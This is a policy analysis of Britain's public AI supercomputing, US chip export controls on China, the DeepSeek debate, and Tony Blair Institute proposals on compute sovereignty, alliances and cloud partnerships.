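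Davies and Vipra also recommend that governments explore conditions on access, mainly to stop private firms from capturing the benefits of public spending. They warn that public compute can strengthen the companies that already dominate AI, because there are few independent suppliers. Requiring every user to pass a safety test would not solve this problem, because it arises when the government buys the chips.

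### What Britain had built by late 2026

The first stage of the AI Research Resource cost £250 million and consists of two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) lists the resource's intended users as public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized firms. The government has committed £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

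Isambard-AI, the highest-ranked British machine, has about 5,400 Nvidia "superchips", according to The Free Press Journal's *China Reclaims Global Supercomputing Crown With LineShine Debut*. That is less than a fifth of the number TBI asked for in 2023, although Isambard-AI's chips are newer than many on sale then.

Cambridge added a third machine in June 2026. The government had promised £36 million to raise the University of Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring 2026, with free access for British researchers and start-ups. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* describes the new supercomputer, built with AMD and Dell, as the country's largest platform for using AI in science. The supercomputer's two systems entered the TOP500 list in 67th and 68th place, the trade publication Capacity reported.

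Sunrise, a related machine for fusion research, is at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site at Culham in Oxfordshire. UKAEA's *SUNRISE* gives its speed as up to 6.76 exaflops for AI-accelerated modelling, which is not comparable with the high-precision scores that determine TOP500 rank. Culham is also the first of Britain's AI Growth Zones, where the government offers data-centre developers easier planning and better access to power, much as TBI had advised. The Labour government cancelled a new supercomputer planned for Edinburgh in 2024 and revived the project in 2025. The two main parties have argued over whether the previous government had ever funded it.

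Britain's early machines have supported 414 projects from 43 universities, according to a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, reported in Salmon (2026), *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs that it was becoming a constraint as the state's Sovereign AI fund began giving start-ups computing time. As other countries kept building, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

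Future demand is much less certain. The consultancy Technopolis, also working for the government, put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on H100-class chips and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of today's demand. The two estimates can't be measuring the same thing, because Isambard-AI's chips would supply only about 47 million hours a year if they ran without a break, or about 0.14 per cent of the lower estimate of demand. The 15 per cent may partly reflect who answered the survey, since Technopolis thought its respondents were disproportionately users of national facilities, as Salmon notes. If the forecast is roughly right about growth, demand will rise about thirtyfold by 2031, and the planned twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource would not keep up.

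## Chip export controls and the choices of Britain and its allies

Britain's public supercomputers run mostly on American-designed chips, so its plans depend partly on what the American government lets companies sell. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most capable AI chips from China. A company needs a licence to sell a listed chip to a Chinese buyer, and the US Commerce Department can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. The rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

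The policy has changed often:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for leading-edge chips, and bars US citizens from working with Chinese chipmakers without approval |
| October 2023 | Extends the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
| January 2025 | Announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip exports to all but 18 close allies; rescinded in May |
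| April to August 2025 | Bans sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, reverses the ban, then issues licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The Washington think tank ITIF complained in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) that the Trump administration had yet to develop a "clear and consistent policy". Policy reversals may matter as much as the restrictions to an ally planning a data centre that will take years to build.

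### From escalation to a security dilemma

Eight weeks after the first rules came out, TBI called them "an escalation in great power rivalry" in techUK's *International Collaboration to Prevent the Next Digital Divide* (2022). It accepted that governments could not take geopolitics out of the technology, but thought they could still avoid a zero-sum game.

That is difficult when one side aims to stay ahead. According to a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, the Biden administration wanted "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI and advanced chips. Only one country can hold that lead, even if both become richer by using AI.

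By December 2023 the Tony Blair Institute was warning that the latest controls could make Asia's computing diverge from the West's, as countries developed their own chips that might not work well with Western software. Much of the world's AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another design takes work. If enough developers switch, the tools and skills on each side become less useful on the other. "Asia" was too broad, though, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the 18 allies that the Diffusion Rule spared. A split between China and everyone who buys American chips is more likely.

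The 2024 report moved from markets to security with the idea of a "security dilemma", in which each side's precautions alarm the other and leave both less safe. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Compute fits the second condition well, because a country can use the same cluster to design medicines or to find weaknesses in another country's networks.

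Secrecy makes the motive even harder to judge. The Tony Blair Institute described an "HPC iron curtain" around China's high-performance computers and predicted that the balance of compute would become harder to verify. If China hides a machine because it fears further sanctions, American officials who can't see what China has may plan for the worst and tighten the controls, which would give China another reason to hide the next machine. China interrupted this pattern when it entered LineShine in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, but disclosing one machine reveals little about the others.

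The rivalry is only partly a security dilemma. In a pure one, neither side wants more than safety, but TBI listed industrial espionage among the ways the two countries try to check each other's power. In a 2026 anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian Lawrence Freedman argued that domestic pressures can lock states into such competitions as much as real geopolitical need does. If he is right, better information about Chinese supercomputers would ease the rivalry less than TBI's account implies. Verity Harding warned in the same collection that calling the rivalry an arms race sidelines middle powers such as Britain.

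### DeepSeek and the case for controls

TBI said little about what the controls might achieve. David Feith of the Hudson Institute argued for them in testimony in June 2026. He called compute "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race" because China has less computing power than America and its allies, and what it has is of lower quality. He noted that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. Chinese executives have some reason to exaggerate, since complaints might help to get the rules relaxed, but they are also admitting a weakness to investors and customers.

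DeepSeek became the most cited evidence against the controls. On 20 January 2025 the company, then less than two years old, released R1, a model good enough that many people reconsidered how far behind China was. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months.

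Much of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. A rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter for each token would have needed about 18 times as many.

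Critics of the controls argued that Chinese engineers had learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Defenders replied that DeepSeek had trained its model on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed. Nvidia had designed these slower chips to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell them to China until October 2023. The published figure also left out earlier experiments, and an American company with far more chips can copy an efficient design. R1 is good evidence that controls could not stop China from building a strong model, but much weaker evidence that chips had stopped mattering, because a company also needs them to run experiments and serve its users.

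The argument over chip controls is partly about what counts as success. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), the London think tank Chatham House argued that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Feith could accept that and still favour controls, since a delay has value to anyone who thinks the next few years will be decisive. The Business Times report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) suggests how long the delay might be. Unnamed sources said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The forecast comes from people with an interest in the outcome, but it points to a real setback for the company.

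The controls may have been weakest on chipmaking machines. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes*, a witness argued that America had restricted advanced chips but left large gaps in its controls on the equipment that makes them, and that these gaps had helped China's chip industry to advance. Garson warned in 2022 that if suppliers suddenly left Russia en masse, it would look for replacements. She has not applied this reasoning to China, but it suggests that the American policy gave Chinese companies a reason to replace Nvidia, while still letting them get some of the equipment they needed to do so.

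### Three options for countries in between

The Tony Blair Institute set out three broad options for other states in 2024. They could "bandwagon", or side with one of the two superpowers in return for assured access to compute. They could exploit the rivalry by building an alternative for non-aligned countries. Or they could pay for sovereign compute and risk owning expensive machines that lag behind the leaders' and losing their best engineers to countries with better machines.

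Many governments can't choose freely between American and Chinese technology. TBI noted that Huawei had built 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, which makes it harder for the countries using those networks to deal with American restrictions. A government may need American chips for its data centres and Chinese equipment to connect people to them.

Siding with America has since looked less secure. Britain was on the list of 18 allies with preferential status, but that status lasted only a few months before Washington dropped the whole scheme. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) observed that middle powers were finding access to American technology less stable, or more conditional, than they had assumed. It said a British strategy that relied on closeness to the US alone looked less sensible "with every passing day".

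The November 2026 rule is a harder test for the non-aligned option. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres to get computing power without importing the hardware. The new rule puts those data centres under licence, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Malaysia, which TBI had held up as a model, attracted both Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Such a country can still do business with both sides, but if it fills its data centres with American chips, Washington has a say in which Chinese customers it may serve. TBI's other example of a new hub, a planned AI centre in Saudi Arabia, was a partnership with the American chip company Groq.

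TBI foresaw that countries would be caught between America and China. It paid less attention to how much a non-aligned data centre would still depend on one of them. A data centre that America could not restrict would need chips made without American technology, and China is the most likely source.

Sovereign compute has a similar problem. Public ownership protects Britain against a cloud company withdrawing a service, but not against a long refusal to sell it chips, which would leave the country with the outdated machines TBI warned about.

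### A "NATO for the internet"

The Tony Blair Institute's boldest proposal predates the chip controls. *The Open Internet on the Brink*, published on 30 September 2021, called for a Digital Infrastructure and Defence Alliance (DIDA). The alliance would begin with the "D10" (the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea) and later admit any state that committed itself to liberal internet values.

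The alliance's members would support one another roughly as NATO members do under Article 5, the treaty's collective defence clause. If sabotage or a hostile supplier cut a member's connection, the others might restore it by satellite. If a supplier stopped selling chips to a member over its vote in a standards body, another member could "step in to help bridge the gap". The members would also align their regulation and invest in networks in poorer countries. TBI estimated that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost about $450 billion, or 0.02 per cent of the main donor countries' national income each year.

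Garson co-wrote a companion report in the series, *Hidden Frontiers*, and has argued for the alliance herself. She told Martin Cooper, in *Protecting the internet from cables to humans*, that "there will be help" if another country threatened to cut off a member's cables or chips. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Internationalism* (2022) session, she compared the alliance to a backup generator. She also complained that governments too often treat semiconductors as a trade issue when they are equally a matter of security and standards, and so make trade-offs without seeing the effect on the whole system.

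The Internet Governance Project criticised the proposal early on, in *How Not to Reform Internet Governance* (2021). It called TBI's account of the threats to the open internet "quite accurate", but the title strongly suggests that it disapproved of the remedies.

Chips are the hardest thing for such an alliance to guarantee. TBI acknowledged that their supply is fixed in the short run because new factories take so long to build. A member could therefore help another only by giving up chips it had ordered for itself. The list of founders left out Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. It included India, and TBI thought guaranteed chips might overcome India's doubts about an open internet. By 2022 TBI was addressing the proposal to the signatories of the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which India had not signed.

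The more serious weakness is that TBI designed the alliance to resist pressure from a rival, with China as the main example, and expected America to help provide the security. It even suggested that greater American and European control over chip supply could help, since both could then offer allies a guarantee. Under the Diffusion Rule, India would have been the only one of the ten founders to face American limits. An ally could hardly have made up the shortfall, because American rules also cover the resale of American chips. To be useful now, the alliance would need a promise from Washington not to cut members off, which TBI's plan did not include.

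### Shared machines and compute diplomacy

Sharing computers between neighbouring countries is less ambitious and already works. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools European money to build supercomputers that no single small country could justify. Its LUMI machine is in northern Finland, where the cold air makes cooling cheaper, and seven other countries in the consortium use it. A fifth of its capacity is reserved for Finnish companies. Estonia, which has highly digital public services but little compute, relies on LUMI.

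The Tony Blair Institute saw similar possibilities for sharing in South-East Asia, where countries could use Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, but expected more difficulty in Africa, where many states restrict the movement of data across borders. Sharing a supercomputer spreads its cost and lets more people use it, but doesn't change where its chips come from. LUMI's come from AMD, another American company.

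In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed a larger role for Britain in what it called compute diplomacy. Britain would set up a "compute-knowledge exchange bank" to teach other governments how to build and use infrastructure, and help them form teams like Britain's AI Taskforce to test advanced models. The Foreign Office would support a Digital Development Corps of students, retirees and technology workers on sabbatical, who would volunteer in poorer countries. A separate development fund would subsidise access to AI servers.

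Most of this offers expertise, which suits a country short of compute. TBI argued for British leadership on the grounds that no other country had carried out a comprehensive review of its compute. A year later it used "compute diplomacy" differently, to mean countries with growing capacity offering it to their neighbours. It named Australia, India, Malaysia, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not Britain.

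The 2023 proposal for an international panel to keep a global register of leading-edge chips, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, deserved more attention than TBI gave it. If governments knew roughly how many such chips a rival had, they would have less reason to assume the worst, so the register would address the verification problem TBI raised in 2024. It would need China to report honestly and America to accept the result. The US Congress has been considering a one-sided version, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Washington would get information about American chips abroad, but Beijing would get none.

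### Cloud partners, advisers and donors

TBI also advised governments to work closely with the companies that own most of the compute. It wrote in its 2023 report that countries with the strongest relationships with large technology providers would be "best placed" to provide good computing infrastructure. The advice is reasonable for a country with few engineers and little capital, because renting capacity is quicker than building it and the provider bears the risk that the machines become outdated.

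The advice also suits the providers, so TBI's links to them are relevant. The 2023 report named three cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as key partners. None of them had anyone on that year's steering committee, although Oracle did. Microsoft and Nvidia joined the 2024 committee, which also included academics and public officials. One was Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute, which says he has since become TBI's director for science and technology policy.

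Oracle also has a financial connection to TBI through its co-founder, Larry Ellison. Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman reported in 2025 that his foundation had given or pledged more than £250 million to the institute since 2021. A donor of that size can affect an institute's choice of subjects and staff without editing its reports. None of this shows that Oracle or Ellison shaped the advice on cloud partnerships.

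The evidence in the text is mixed. The 2024 report, which had more suppliers on its committee, discussed the dangers more openly. The Tony Blair Institute noted that American cloud companies fall under the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data even from servers abroad. It also wrote that the top ten cloud providers accounted for more than half of the year's $138.9 billion in spending on AI servers. Yet it treated fears of "digital colonialism" mainly as an obstacle to states working with large technology companies, and gave much less space to whether those fears were justified.

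*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, was more sceptical of Britain's own partnerships and asked whether they amounted to sovereignty or "managed dependence". Public services adopt AI to save money and buy from established suppliers by default, so British AI companies struggle to find the first large customers they need to grow. The report's solution was for the government to use its own purchasing to support them, which TBI largely overlooked in its advice on partnerships. A state that buys some of its AI from smaller firms has alternatives when a large provider raises its prices or changes its terms. This would help little with chips, because Britain has few chip suppliers of its own.

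### Later positions

Garson appears to have said little in public about DeepSeek or the chip controls since 2025, although she still speaks about technology and power. According to the notes for Seedcamp's *Decoding Modern Challenges*, a podcast from April 2025, she discussed technology companies as geopolitical actors and the future of defence. A year later, she discussed digital sovereignty and the power of technology companies on The Outside Context's *The Sixth Domain*, whose notes describe her as the founder of a firm called GeopolitIQ. Neither set of notes mentions export controls, so her 2022 comments remain the best guide to her views on chips.

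The Tony Blair Institute has moved towards a more selective idea of sovereignty. Its "Control, Steer, Depend" framework, published in January 2026 after Garson had left, distinguishes what a state should control from what it can steer and where it can accept dependence. This is more practical than choosing one of the three broad strategies from 2024, because a country can control its health records while depending on foreign chips. The institute's *Governments Must Have “Digital Back-Ups” to Keep Services Running During Future Crises* (May 2026) urged governments to create "digital embassies" to keep critical systems running through war or cyber-attack. Ukraine did something similar in 2022 when it moved government data abroad.

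British ministers now use similar language. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that AI sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" and not isolation, PoliticsHome reported. In October, Chatham House argued in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Such a group could share supercomputers and agree on what to demand from cloud companies, but it would still have to bargain with Washington to secure its supply of advanced chips.
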